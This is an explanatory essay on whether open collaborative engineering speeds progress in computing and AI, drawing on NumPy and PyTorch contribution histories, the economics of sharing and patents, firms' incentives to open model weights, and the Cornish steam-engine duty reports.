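# Open collaborative engineering as a driver of progress in computing and AI

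## What open collaborative engineering is and what is claimed for it

Open collaborative engineering is the practice of designing and improving technology in public, so that people and firms with no contract between them can use and add to one another's work. Its best-known product is open source software, whose source code anyone may read, use, change and pass on under a public licence. The practice also extends to processor designs, datasets and the trained parameters of AI models. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Ding and colleagues, 2025) defines open collaboration as a loop in which participants take something from a public common, work on it, and release the result back into it. The definition covers both people who work together directly and people who never meet and only reuse what others have shared.

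### One contribution, from proposal to release

NumPy is the library that most scientific programs in Python use for arithmetic on large arrays of numbers. One of its functions, np.unique, takes an array and returns each distinct value once. The older method sorts the whole array, which puts duplicates side by side, and then drops the repeats. Sorting n items takes on the order of n log n steps. A hash table needs only about n steps, because the program computes a storage slot from each item and checks whether the item is already there. However, this method may return the values unsorted.

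In June 2022 Miles Cranmer and Ralf Gommers (2022) discussed a faster method for integers on NumPy's public mailing list. Cranmer said a hash table could one day speed up the function for other kinds of data too, but guessed that most people used it on integers anyway, while admitting to having no data. Three years later NumPy's developers were doing roughly what Cranmer had described. They extended the hash method to text, and on 11 August 2025 a contributor with the username math-hiyoko proposed extending it to floating-point and complex numbers by opening a pull request on GitHub, which hosts the code. A pull request is a proposed code change that a maintainer reviews and accepts or rejects.

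NumPy's contributor guide describes how such a proposal proceeds. The contributor makes a personal copy of the code (a "fork"), works on a separate branch, and writes tests that fail before the change and pass afterwards. Once the pull request is open, anyone may comment on it, often line by line. Every update triggers automated builds and tests, which must all pass. At least one member of the core team must then approve the change, even if an insider wrote it. If users will notice the change, the contributor also writes a short release note.

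NumPy 2.4.0 came out on 20 December 2025, a little over four months after math-hiyoko's proposal, and included the new method for complex numbers. The proposal's title also mentioned floating-point numbers, but the release notes list only complex ones. In NumPy's own benchmark on arrays of 200,000 complex numbers, the hash method was about 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast as sorting when a fifth of the values were distinct, and about five times as fast when one in 500 was. The text version, in the same release, processed about a billion strings in 33.5 seconds, compared with 498 seconds for sorting. Neither change was among the release's listed highlights. NumPy receives a great deal of ordinary work like this. NumPy 2.5.0, a later release that Harris announced in *Numpy 2.5.0 Released*, contains 555 pull requests from 132 contributors.

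Users get the changes in a new release only when they upgrade. Many projects run a bot that detects new versions of the libraries they depend on and opens a pull request to upgrade them. One such pull request, listed on ecosyste.ms as *build(deps): bump numpy from 2.3.5 to 2.4.0*, was still open about six months later.

Many contributions go less smoothly. Much AI research runs on PyTorch, a software library for writing and training machine-learning models. In PyTorch's *Fix random_mps_impl to accept non-contiguous tensors*, a contributor tried to repair random-number generation on Apple's graphics processors. A reviewer approved the change, but the merge failed because of a failed test job on an Apple machine. A reviewer also asked why the contributor had deleted a test, and the contributor restored it in another form. Later a user, ElanaPearl, found that a model had failed to train because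 of a related fault on the same processors. A newer release had already fixed that fault, but the random-number operations still had it in PyTorch 2.10 on older versions of macOS, and ElanaPearl submitted another fix.

Passing review does not guarantee that a change is correct, either. *A small MPS debugging story* is an engineer's account of a PyTorch change that maintainers removed after it gave wrong numbers only on Apple's processors. The work can also be slow. Ash Vardanian (2026) opened a pull request for a numerical library in 2024. The automated tests first passed after about 900 commits (saved changes), and it took another 200 before the pull request was ready to merge.

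### Why a design does not get used up

Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others. The drawings for a lathe are non-rival because any number of workshops can build from them at once without using them up, whereas only one workshop can use the lathe itself at a time. Software is close to a pure case because a copy costs almost nothing.

Several projects have reused a set of sorting routines from Intel. The routines use instructions, available on some recent processors, that process many numbers at a time. Intel engineer Raghuveer Devulapalli added them to NumPy in February 2023 (TechPowerUp, 2023). NumPy reported speedups on those processors of up to 15 times for 16-bit numbers and 9 times for 64-bit numbers, and thanked Intel for sponsoring the work. PyTorch then adopted the same code, with speedups of up to ten times on large arrays, according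 to Phoronix's *Intel Releases x86-simd-sort 6.0 For Speedy AVX2/AVX-512 Sorting, PyTorch Now Using It*. OpenJDK, the open source version of Java, uses a slightly modified copy, according to the project page, NumPy's *x86-simd-sort*. Intel paid for the routines once, and each project can use them without limiting the others' use.

The resources needed to develop and use a design do get used up. Reviewers have limited time, and NumPy asks contributors to test on their own machines first to avoid wasting shared test servers. With AI models, much more gets used up, because running a model takes hardware and electricity every time. In a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, writes that sharing an idea does not exhaust it, but a system under an open licence can still be out of reach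 for people who lack the data, computing infrastructure and expertise to operate it.

### The layers of an AI system, and what is open in each

An AI model rests on a stack of other technologies, and the degree of openness changes from one layer to the next.

| Layer | Open | Usually closed |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction sets (the operations a processor can carry out) and chip designs | RISC-V, an instruction set that anyone may build to | The x86 and Arm instruction sets; the detailed designs of the leading AI chips |
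| Data-centre hardware | Some designs for servers, racks and power supplies | Much of the design of the largest AI clusters |
| Operating system | Linux | Windows; the firmware inside many devices |
| Numerical libraries | NumPy, x86-simd-sort | Many of the libraries that chip makers write for their own chips |
| Framework | PyTorch, TensorFlow | AI companies' in-house training code |
| Datasets | Common Crawl (web pages), ImageNet (labelled images) | The training data of most commercial models |
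| Benchmarks | Public test questions and scoring code | Questions held back to prevent cheating; internal tests |
| Papers | Preprints that anyone can read | Methods that companies treat as trade secrets |
| Model weights | Downloadable models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | The main commercial models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |

Open layers often sit on closed ones. PyTorch is open source, but much of the world's AI training relies on CUDA, Nvidia's largely proprietary software, to run on the chip. Open layers also appeared at different times. In 2007, according to Linåker and colleagues, sixteen AI scientists publicly complained that their field had powerful algorithms but did not share working code for them. By late 2025, GitHub had more than five million AI-related projects, up from one million in 2020, according to a count cited in Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward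 Openness* (2026), which also notes that a project can be publicly available without being open in any meaningful sense.

That warning matters most for model weights. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, though its training data and full training method may stay private. With the weights alone, users can run the model and adapt it by training it further, but they cannot rebuild it or find out what data its developers used and why. In this respect the weights are more like a finished program than source code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, therefore calls an AI system open source only if its developers release the weights, the code, and either the training data or sufficiently detailed information about it. It argues that when developers withhold the data and code, their decisions become the defaults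 for everyone who builds on the model. About 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, so a small number of developers set those defaults. The organisation campaigns for open source and has an interest in the stricter standard, but the practical difference it describes is real.

Publication alone does even less to let others build on the work. A paper may explain a method well enough for readers to learn it but include no code, and a patent may bar them from using the method. Even code on a public website remains under copyright, and without a licence others generally have no right to modify and share it.

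All of this concerns access rights, the freedom to use a technology. Control rights, the power to decide how the technology will develop, are separate. Anyone may copy NumPy and alter the copy, but only the core team decides what goes into NumPy itself. Meta's transfer of PyTorch to the Linux Foundation changed who had formal control of the project, but the licence let outsiders use and change the code both before and after.

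Open access to the code limits the control of those who run a project to some extent, because unhappy users can copy the code and develop it on their own. They then have to maintain their copy, and they can't as easily get everyone else's improvements. Outsiders can also gain control by earning trust. NumPy's commit log shows that Devulapalli, the engineer who brought in Intel's sorting code, later merged another contributor's change. The change's branch name, "rvv_auto_vectorization", suggests it was meant for RISC-V, a competitor of Intel's own instruction set.

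### Three claims that need different evidence

People who argue for open engineering often treat three claims as one: that sharing speeds progress, that the gains compound, and that compounding gains can outpace biological cognition. Someone could accept any one of these claims and still doubt the next.

The claim that **sharing speeds progress** is about rates. Supporting it would take evidence that the same technology advances faster with sharing than without, given similar money, talent and compute (the amount of arithmetic the work uses, or the hardware that performs it). The np.unique story shows that after December 2025 nobody using NumPy had to write their own fast version. It doesn't show that sharing sped up progress, because hash tables are decades old and some trading firm may have had a fast private version for years. The saved effort must also be weighed against the effect on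 incentives, since a firm that cannot keep an improvement to itself may decline to pay for it.

The claim that **the gains compound** is stronger than it sounds. Engineers do build on one another's gains. Google's *Vectorized and performance-portable Quicksort* (2022) describes a sorting program that runs on six instruction sets and beats earlier specialised programs. Its developers took a technique from an earlier program for one family of processors and added a known way to imitate an instruction that other processors lack. The same happens in AI training. Keller Jordan published code in *Muon optimizer* for a new optimizer, the rule by which training adjusts a model's parameters. When pengdurice and PKUWZP added it to DeepSpeed, a popular library for training large models, they thanked another contributor, qimcis, in *Enabling Muon Optimizer in DeepSpeed* for an earlier attempt that had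 given them a starting point. PyTorch now includes Muon as well.

These are cases of accumulation, but compounding also requires that a gain make later gains come faster. If a technology has efficiency A and engineers add a fixed amount b each year, A grows linearly, and its percentage growth, b/A, shrinks as A gets larger. If each year's gain is instead proportional to A, so that dA/dt = gA, then A grows exponentially and doubles every (ln 2)/g years. Even a record of exponential growth would not be enough to show compounding, because the number of engineers and their funding may have grown exponentially too. The evidence has to relate progress to the effort that went into it over a long period.

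A large speed-up in one function can make little difference to a whole program. Under Amdahl's law, if a function takes up a share p of a program's running time and becomes s times as fast, the whole program becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. If np.unique accounts for 2% of a program's running time, making it 15 times as fast speeds up the program by about 1.9%, and no further improvement to that function could bring the total above about 2.04%. For the program to keep getting faster, people have to keep improving its other components.

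The claim that **compounding can outpace biological cognition** is certainly true if it means that software changes faster than evolution changes brains. The stronger claim is that shared engineering can produce systems that do the intellectual work better than people do, and can then go on improving without waiting for them. Evidence for this would have to compare people and machines on the same measure and show that human judgment was no longer the slowest step. NumPy's rules currently require a core team member to approve every change, so its development still depends on human judgment.

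### The missing comparison

The main difficulty with all three claims is that nobody can observe the same technology being developed in secret. Intel, for example, paid for its sorting code and made the processors whose instructions made the code fast. NumPy's openness gave the code a ready route to users, and the code's own public licence let PyTorch and Java adopt it. Without a closed version of NumPy that received the same money from Intel, we can't tell how much of the gain came from Intel's support and how much from openness.

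Comparing open products with closed ones does not solve the problem, because the comparison can understate or overstate the value of openness. Closed projects use open components, so some of the benefit of sharing is credited to the closed group. But progress inside companies leaves few public traces, so counting visible advances overstates open work's contribution. Firms also choose what to release. Intel, for example, sells more processors if popular software runs fast on them, so it might well have funded the sorting code under some other arrangement.

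Researchers have several partial substitutes for the missing comparison. Economic theory predicts when sharing should help or hurt. Case histories and long-run measurements show how particular technologies developed and how fast. Experiments and natural experiments, in which access changes for some people but not others, come closest to a proper control group. Public contests and open AI projects leave a record of who contributed what and what happened next.

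## Economic theory: why sharing can speed progress or slow it

Some firms publish their improvements for free, although the textbook argument about invention implies that this is a mistake. Research costs money and copying is cheap, so a firm whose rivals copy its discovery may never earn the money back. That gives it a reason to keep secrets. Patents let the inventor exclude imitators for a while, but they also slow the invention's spread. Firms have shared freely often enough that economists have proposed several explanations, each of which holds only under certain conditions.

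### Why rivals share

Robert Allen's *Collective invention* (1983) described such sharing among English ironmakers. Eric von Hippel's *Democratizing Innovation* (2005) recounts that between 1850 and 1875, employees of competing firms published their furnace designs and performance data. Over the same years, the industry built taller chimneys, blew hotter air into its furnaces and used less energy.

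Iron firms learned faster by sharing their results because they could not work out the best furnace design from theory. Sonali Shah, in a passage reproduced in P2P Foundation's *User Firms in the 18th Century Iron Industry* (despite the title, the firms were from the 19th century), explains that the science was poorly understood and no one could predict the effect of a design change. Each new furnace was therefore an experiment. A firm that built one furnace every five years learned from one trial in that time, but if twenty such firms published their results, each could learn from twenty.

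The mechanism weakens if firms stop building, because they then have no new results to publish. It also weakens if one firm is large enough to run most of the trials itself, or if theory improves until a firm can calculate the answer in private. Alessandro Nuvolari, in *Open source software development*, treats open source as a case of collective invention. But pooling trials matters less for software than it did for furnaces, because a programmer can try twenty versions of a function in an afternoon.

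Von Hippel's theory concerns users who improve a product for their own use, such as a bank that rewrites its credit-checking software. He says an innovator "freely reveals" a design when it gives up all intellectual property rights and shares the information with everyone on equal terms. This can be sensible because the secret would often get out a little later anyway. Several firms usually know something similar, and the secret lasts only until the firm with the least to lose reveals it. If ten firms know equivalent methods and each has a 10% chance of revealing its own in a given year, the chance that none does is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Von Hippel cites a survey of 100 American firms, which found that the details of a new product or process generally leaked within about a year.

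Patents also give many innovators little protection. In another survey he cites, of 650 research executives in 130 industries, all groups except those in chemicals and pharmaceuticals judged patents relatively ineffective. The case for revealing innovations freely is much weaker where patents work or secrets can be kept. Direct rivalry also reduces sharing. In a study of four communities of sports enthusiasts who modified their own equipment, members of the two more competitive communities were less willing to share, though still quite willing.

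Leaks also lower the expected benefit of sharing. If rivals would learn a method within a year anyway, the inventor loses little by revealing it today, but doing so speeds up everyone else by only about a year.

### Reputation and complements

Software raised a further puzzle because many contributors were unpaid individuals. Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, in *The Simple Economics of Open Source* (2000), argue that programmers weigh the time they give up against an immediate benefit, such as fixing a fault that annoys them, and a delayed one, such as a better job or the respect of their peers. They call the delayed benefit the signalling incentive. It is stronger when the people programmers want to impress can see the work, when effort makes a real difference to the result, and when the result reveals talent. Open code strengthens this incentive because outsiders can read what someone wrote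 and judge how hard the problem was.

Their evidence comes from documents and interviews on three projects: the Apache web server, the programming language Perl and the email program Sendmail. Each founder started with a problem at work, and companies such as IBM later hired many Apache contributors. But all three projects succeeded, and the sample leaves out people who put the same effort into projects that nobody noticed, so it can't show how often contributors benefit through reputation.

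Lerner and Tirole also expect signalling rewards to be weak for work that has little audience, such as documentation, technical support, simple interfaces and compatibility with older versions. Programmers may also abandon a project because they expect others to. Many programmers working on the text editor XEmacs seem to have moved elsewhere once its popularity first dipped.

Firms have a different reason to contribute. They sell complements, which are products that people use with the free one. Suppose a buyer will pay at most $500 for a processor and an operating system together. If the operating system's price falls from $100 to nothing, the chip maker can charge that buyer up to $100 more. Intel therefore stands to gain if Linux displaces Windows, even though it cannot sell Linux.

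A firm gains from releasing its code when the extra profit on a complementary product exceeds the profit the code would have earned. A firm meets this condition most easily when it is losing in the code's own market, as Netscape was when it released much of its browser code in 1998 under the name Mozilla. By early 2000, outside developers had made only about two dozen postings. Lerner and Tirole guessed that the release had come too late and that programmers distrusted Netscape's control. Despite this slow start, the code later became the basis of the Firefox browser.

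### When being copied helps the inventor

In *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation* (2009), James Bessen and Eric Maskin go further and argue that an inventor can profit from being copied. Their model has two firms. If one does research, it succeeds with probability p₁. If both do, at least one succeeds with probability p₂, which is higher because they try different approaches. Research costs a firm c with probability q and otherwise costs nothing, and only that firm knows which. Without patents, either firm can copy the other's success, and each then earns a share s of the innovation's value v.

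Consider a single invention worth v to society. The chance of success is p₁ = 0.5 if one firm does the research and p₂ = 0.75 if two do. When research costs the second firm c = 1, society gains from its effort if 0.25v is more than 1, so v must be above 4. But the firm collects only a share s = 0.5 of the value and could wait and copy instead, so it does the research only if v is above 8. When v is between 4 and 8, worthwhile research doesn't happen. A patent would fix that, which is the traditional case for patents.

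When each invention makes the next one possible, a success is worth more because later inventions depend on it. With q at 0.1, the second firm's threshold drops from 8 to 2.2. If a patent is broad enough to block the next invention, its holder can license its rival but doesn't know the rival's costs. Setting a fee low enough for a high-cost rival reduces the holder's income by 1 every time, but saves research that would otherwise be lost one time in ten. The holder therefore charges the lower fee only if v exceeds 11.1. When v is between 2.2 and 11.1, both firms always do research without patents, but with patents the second firm sometimes drops out.

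The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If copying is instant and entry costs nothing, revenue falls to zero and inventors need protection. If both firms would follow the same approach, p₂ equals p₁ and the second firm adds nothing. If research is nearly always costly (q close to 1), the patent holder sets its fee low and patents do better. The claim that society gains on average also assumes that highly valuable inventions are not much rarer than modest ones.

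Bessen and Maskin's argument also concerns weak patents, which differ from open code. In one of their examples, rivals copied the built-in graphics of the Lotus spreadsheet while its source code stayed secret. They favour rules that stop plain knock-offs but allow different follow-on products. In *Knowledge Sharing Among Inventors*, Bessen and Nuvolari (2016) found that sharing promoted innovation in past centuries, sometimes alongside patents and sometimes without them.

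### More ideas to combine

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), Martin Weitzman models new ideas as combinations of old ones. In this model, sharing can help even when no two firms work on the same problem. If ten firms have ten ideas each and keep them secret, each can try 45 pairs, for a total of 450. If they pool their 100 ideas, they can try 4,950 pairs, 4,500 of which combine ideas from different firms.

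*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on this research, follows the same 100 ideas further. If 1% of pairs work, the first round produces 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 untested pairs, which yield about 61 more. Growth is modest for several rounds and then accelerates sharply. At $1 million a test, the entire American economy of 2020, at $21 trillion a year, could test 21 million pairs, but by the sixth period 153 million are waiting. From then on, extra ideas add almost nothing because nobody can get to them. Weitzman's main conclusion is that growth is ultimately limited by the ability to process ideas into usable form.

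Sharing ideas therefore helps most where ideas are scarce and easy to test. Where testing is the bottleneck, it helps more to publish results, including failures, so that other firms don't test ideas that have already failed.

More combinations also bring diminishing returns if excellent ones are very rare. Charles Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022) shows that when quality follows an exponential distribution, the best of K combinations improves only with the logarithm of K. Testing 4,950 pairs instead of 450, eleven times as many, raises the expected quality of the best by only about 36%. In Jones's model, growth stays exponential only if the number of ingredients that researchers have evaluated also grows exponentially.

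### Ten teams with one improvement each

Suppose ten teams work on the same kind of program, and each finds one independent way to make it 10% more efficient. If they keep their improvements secret, each team's program becomes 1.10 times as efficient. If they share everything and the improvements multiply, each program becomes 1.1^10, or about 2.59, times as efficient. If instead half the improvements duplicate others, five distinct ones remain, and sharing makes each program 1.1^5, or about 1.61, times as efficient.

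Sharing may also discourage research. Without duplicates, each team still does better than in secrecy as long as the ten together produce more than one find. If finds fall in proportion to effort, effort could drop by almost 90% before the gain disappeared, or by almost 80% if half the finds were duplicates.

These margins are wide partly because the comparison is with perfect secrecy. If each team would have learned four of the other nine finds through leaks, it would have reached 1.61 without deliberate sharing. With ten distinct finds to start from, a fall in effort of more than half would then wipe out the benefit of sharing. If research is profitable only with exclusive rights, as may be true for some drugs, effort could fall to zero, leaving nothing to share.

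The example also shows why sharing can break down. A team that uses the other nine discoveries but hides its own reaches 2.59, while the rest reach 1.1^9, or about 2.36. All ten are far better off than in secrecy, but the team that cheats has a 10% lead. Whether it cheats depends on which earns it more, being ahead of rivals or having a better product in absolute terms. Some licences limit the temptation. Under the General Public License, which the Free Software Foundation introduced in the 1980s, anyone who distributes a modified version must release its source code on the same terms.

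### The ideas production function

To follow progress over many rounds, economists use an ideas production function, which relates the speed of improvement to research effort and to the level already reached:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^φ

Here A is efficiency, R is research effort and δ is a constant that sets the scale. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this form to AI companies, where R combines researchers' labour and the compute they use for research.

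The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers repeating one another's work. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the gain in a given period. Duplication puts λ below 1. If λ is 0.7, doubling effort multiplies the gain by 2^0.7, or about 1.62.

The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects new progress. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ R^λ A^(φ−1). If φ is 1, the same effort always produces the same percentage growth, so progress compounds. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find. At φ = 0.3, for example, each doubling of efficiency cuts the percentage growth from a given effort by about 38%.

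Together the two exponents determine the returns to research, r. Moving the A terms to one side and integrating over time gives, once the starting level no longer matters,

A^(1−φ) = (1−φ) δ ∫ R^λ dt

If research effort grows exponentially, the integral grows in proportion to R^λ, and cumulative effort grows in proportion to R. So A is proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power λ/(1−φ), and

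r = λ/(1−φ)

A 1% rise in cumulative effort raises efficiency by about r%. With λ = 0.7 and φ = 0.3, r is 1, so doubling cumulative effort doubles efficiency. If φ is 0 instead, r is 0.7 and the same doubling raises efficiency by 62%. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates r for several kinds of software. According to *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, such estimates fall on both sides of 1 and are very uncertain, partly because counts of a lab's own effort miss the outside research it draws on. The threshold of 1 matters most if AI does the research itself, because a rise in A then also raises R. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers this case.

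The simplest effect of sharing is to increase R. Ten equal teams working in secret each build on their own A with a tenth of the total effort. If they pool their work, the equation implies that efficiency eventually becomes 10^r times higher, which is 10 times if r is 1 and about 3.2 times if r is 0.5. Growth speeds up only while the teams move to the higher level. In the long run, efficiency grows at r times the growth rate of research effort, with or without sharing. If effort grows by 20% a year, a team working alone reaches each level of efficiency about 12.6 years later than the pooled teams.

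Sharing makes growth permanently faster only if it raises λ or φ. It can raise λ by letting researchers see what others have already tried. The argument that it can raise φ comes from *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, by Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl (2017). They interpret φ as a measure of access. Out of a total stock of knowledge A, one researcher can reach only A^φ. If A is a million units and φ is 0.5, that is 1,000 units, or 0.1%. At φ = 0.6 it is about 4,000. Agrawal and colleagues expect searchable digital repositories to raise φ, and even a small increase matters. With λ at 0.7, moving φ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises r from 1.4 to 1.75. But the link between access and φ is an assumption of their model, and they did not measure whether open repositories change φ.

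### Free riding and early convergence

Free riding can get worse as a community grows. Lerner and Tirole describe a model by Justin Johnson in which adding developers does not necessarily make an innovation more likely, because each has more reason to wait for someone else. In a simplified version, a fix is worth 4 units to every developer, and writing it takes effort equivalent to 1 unit. If two developers decide independently, then in equilibrium each writes the fix with probability 75%, and the fix gets written 94% of the time. With ten developers, each writes it with probability 14%, and the fix gets written only 79% of the time.

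One reply is that contributors get benefits that free riders don't. Georg von Krogh and von Hippel call this the private-collective model. A contributor gets a fix that suits its own needs, and if the project accepts the change, others will maintain it. In the example, if writing the fix also brings its author reputation or maintenance savings worth at least 1, nobody has a reason to wait.

That answers the objection for work with a private payoff, but not for general upkeep. A firm that pays for upkeep bears the full cost and shares the benefit with its rivals, so Lerner and Tirole expected company subsidies to stay limited unless the beneficiaries formed a consortium.

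The objection that sharing makes teams converge too early is harder to answer. If ten teams pursue ten unrelated approaches, each with a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 89%. If an early published result draws them all into three approaches, that chance falls to 49%, and if they all adopt the same one, it falls to 20%. In the ideas production function, this corresponds to a lower λ. Von Hippel notes that a freely revealed design can become an informal standard and pre-empt alternatives, giving a lasting advantage to the firm whose circumstances it suits.

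Crowding into one approach has some benefits. Lerner and Tirole point out that a popular field gives researchers a large audience and so a strong reason to do good work. Dissenters can also fork open code to try something else. None of these theories shows which effect is larger. The answer probably depends on timing, because sharing a finished component carries less risk of convergence than sharing a first promising result, when nobody yet knows which approach is best.

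### What companies say they gain

Foundations most closely resemble the consortium that Lerner and Tirole had in mind. In *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, Cailean Osborne (2024) studied 43 cases in which companies donated AI software to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared projects. He analysed the technical pitches made before the donations and the blog posts published after them, along with a questionnaire and interviews.

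The resulting taxonomy sorts the motives of individuals and organisations into social, economic and technological ones. In the earlier research that supplied these categories, individuals contributed mainly for social and technological reasons, such as interest or need. Companies contributed mainly for economic and technological reasons, hoping to cut development costs, recruit programmers and influence industry standards.

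Osborne found that when companies donated projects, moving them from single-company control to open governance was a means to other goals, because outsiders contribute more readily when no single firm is in charge. Open governance eases the fear of hold-up, the risk that the owner will exploit firms that have come to depend on its technology. After Meta handed over PyTorch, for instance, contributions from chip makers rose, though total activity did not. Individual developers inside the companies often championed the donations, so a company's strategy may have started as one engineer's project.

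Pitches and blog posts are written to persuade, and companies have reason to stress motives that sound generous. Meta's executives have been blunter about self-interest. When the company released its Llama 2 model, Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote that "Openness isn't altruism". Mark Zuckerberg told shareholders that PyTorch's wide use had been valuable because it made outside research easier for Meta to adopt.

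### Which firms open their language models

The objection about weaker rewards is most serious for large language models. Training a leading one costs at least tens of millions of dollars, and once the weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can run it. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) models a firm's decision whether to open its model as a trade-off between faster improvement from outside contributors, which benefits the firm's own products, and the ability to sell access immediately.

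Whether a firm opens its model depends on its share of the products that could use it. A small firm has few products to benefit from outside improvements, so it would rather have the revenue from keeping the model closed. A firm that owns nearly all the products already does most of the relevant work, so outsiders add little. The likelihood of opening a model therefore follows an inverted U, highest for firms with a share in between.

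A simplified calculation produces the same shape. Suppose the firm owns a share x of the products and outsiders own the other 1 − x. Outsiders' contributions and the licence fees they would otherwise pay are both proportional to 1 − x. If the firm captures a share x of the value of the contributions, its net gain from opening is (1 − x)(gx − f), where g measures the value of contributions and f the fees. With g = 1 and f = 0.1, opening loses money below a 10% share, is most profitable at 55%, and makes almost no difference near 100%. Habibi argues that language models have so many uses that even the largest technology companies own only a modest share of them, which would explain why some of those companies find opening worthwhile.

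A lead in quality makes firms less willing to share. In Habibi's data on major releases, a model that scored 10 points above the best open model on a 100-point benchmark was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. Large technology companies were about 20% more likely than other for-profit developers to open a model, all else equal. Both patterns fit the theory, but they are correlations. One company, Meta, accounted for many of the prominent open releases, so a shift in its strategy could change these patterns.

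If the pattern holds, open models will tend to come from firms that are behind or only slightly ahead, and the largest advances will stay private longest. Thirty economists and other experts, including Agrawal and Bessen, signed Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI*, which predicts that open AI will help new firms enter and challenge incumbents but includes no estimates. In Habibi's model, the prospect of such competition can give a firm with a large lead a reason to slow the open ecosystem, because slower open rivals make its closed model worth more.

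## Historical cases: from Cornish steam engines to Linux

The mines of Cornwall, in south-west England, left an unusually good numerical record of rival firms publicly improving the steam engine. People in computing have since shared their work on a much larger scale, but the gains are harder to measure.

### Cornish pumping engines

From the eighteenth century, steam engines pumped water out of Cornwall's deep copper and tin mines. Their coal had to be shipped from Wales, so mine owners watched their fuel bills closely. Engineers rated an engine by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot on a bushel (84 pounds) of coal. An engine with a duty of 28 million could raise 12.5 tons of water from a depth of 1,000 feet on one bushel.

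In 1769 James Watt patented an engine that condensed its steam in a separate vessel, so that the main cylinder could stay hot. Watt and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, charged each mine a third of the money it saved on coal. As Nuvolari (2001) recounts in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, the mines came to see these charges as oppressive, and the partners refused to license local engineers who wanted to improve the design. In 1781 Jonathan Hornblower built an engine that used the same steam in two cylinders in turn, but Boulton and Watt obstructed its further development.

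Watt's steam engine patent expired in 1800. Anyone could then copy or alter his engine, but for the next eleven years Cornish mine operators were content to be free of royalties and neglected their engines. In 1811 a group of mine managers started a monthly report on the engines in Cornwall, compiled by Joel Lean, a respected manager. It listed each engine's duty (the work it did per bushel of coal), technical features and operating procedures. The managers wanted to spread good designs and encourage engineers to compete.

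In 1812 Richard Trevithick built a high-pressure engine at the Wheal Prosper mine and did not patent it. The engine admitted steam for only part of each stroke, and the steam's expansion drove the piston the rest of the way. Other engineers copied the layout and kept adjusting it, using higher pressures, larger boilers and better insulation.

| Engine | Duty (millions) |
|---|---|
| John Smeaton's improved pre-Watt engine, 1772 | 9.45 |
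| Watt's first pumping engines | 18 |
| Watt's mature design | 26 |
| Cornish engines in 1821, average | 28 |
| Cornish engines in 1821, best | 47 |
| Cornish engines by 1844, average | over 50 |
| Cornish engines by 1844, best | over 100 |

The Cornish figures come from the engineer William Pole, who wrote in 1844 that the changes had been so gradual he could hardly say who had made them. The average rose by at least 2.5% a year over those 23 years.

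Sharing information suited the mines' investors, who usually held stakes in several mines and so cared more about average engine performance across the district than about one mine's lead over its neighbour. It also suited the independent engineers who designed the engines for a fee, because a good entry in the reports was free advertising. Engineers with Cornish links took out 12 of Britain's 128 steam patents up to 1812, but only 9 of the 1,007 between 1813 and 1852.

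The mines also stayed profitable. Bessen and Nuvolari argue in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents* (2019) that firms can share a better method without losing their profits as long as an older, costlier method still supplies part of the market and keeps the price up. The Dolcoath mine, which reported its engines more than any other in their sample, paid out about £20 for every pound invested, while Cook's Kitchen paid out only 16 pence. The explanation fits Cornwall imperfectly, because the county produced about two-thirds of the world's copper in the 1820s and its output must have affected the price.

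The measurements were valuable partly because theory was wrong. In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer calculated from the accepted theory of heat that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, but the best Cornish engines had already passed that figure by 1821. Nuvolari, in *Data for engineering design*, describes other critics who dismissed the Cornish numbers as exaggerations. Yet also in 1838, the East London Waterworks bought a second-hand Cornish engine under a contract that imposed a penalty if its duty fell below 90 million over twelve months, which suggests that the seller believed such figures were achievable.

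It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the reports. Engines improved little from 1800 to 1811, even though engineers were free to copy designs, which suggests that they also needed comparable data. However, Trevithick's engine arrived at almost the same time as the reports, and a mining boom paid for many new engines on which to try out ideas. *The Evolution of Cornish Duties and the Expansion of the Engineering Industry* (Kitsikopoulos, 2023) also considers the growing number of competent engineers and how they learned their trade. Investment seems to have mattered later too. Lean's successors kept publishing until 1904, but rapid improvement ended around 1846, and average duty slowly declined once the copper mines went into recession after the 1850s.

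Attempts to copy the scheme elsewhere did poorly. People in the textile districts discussed similar reports but did nothing for decades. The Manchester Steam Users' Association, which took Lean's reports as its model in 1855, attracted only a small share of engine users. Its rules identified firms by number unless they agreed to be named, which would have weakened the competition for reputation that helped in Cornwall. Coal was also cheaper in the textile districts, so firms there had less to gain from saving it.

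The Cornish dislike of patents could also keep mines from adopting good engines. In 1841 James Sims patented a two-cylinder engine that soon had the second-best duty in the reports, but most mines avoided it because of the patent.

### IBM's customers and IBM's closed project

Early computers came with little software, and the organisations that installed them needed many of the same basic routines. In 1955, customers using IBM's 704 computer formed a group called SHARE to exchange programs. Salon (2000) describes its members as pooling their resources to make the machines work better and to put pressure on IBM. If 20 sites each need the same ten routines, pooling cuts the number to write from 200 to 10. The saving can be smaller in practice, since programs often need changes before they suit another site.

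IBM had little reason to object, because free programs were a complement to the machines it sold.

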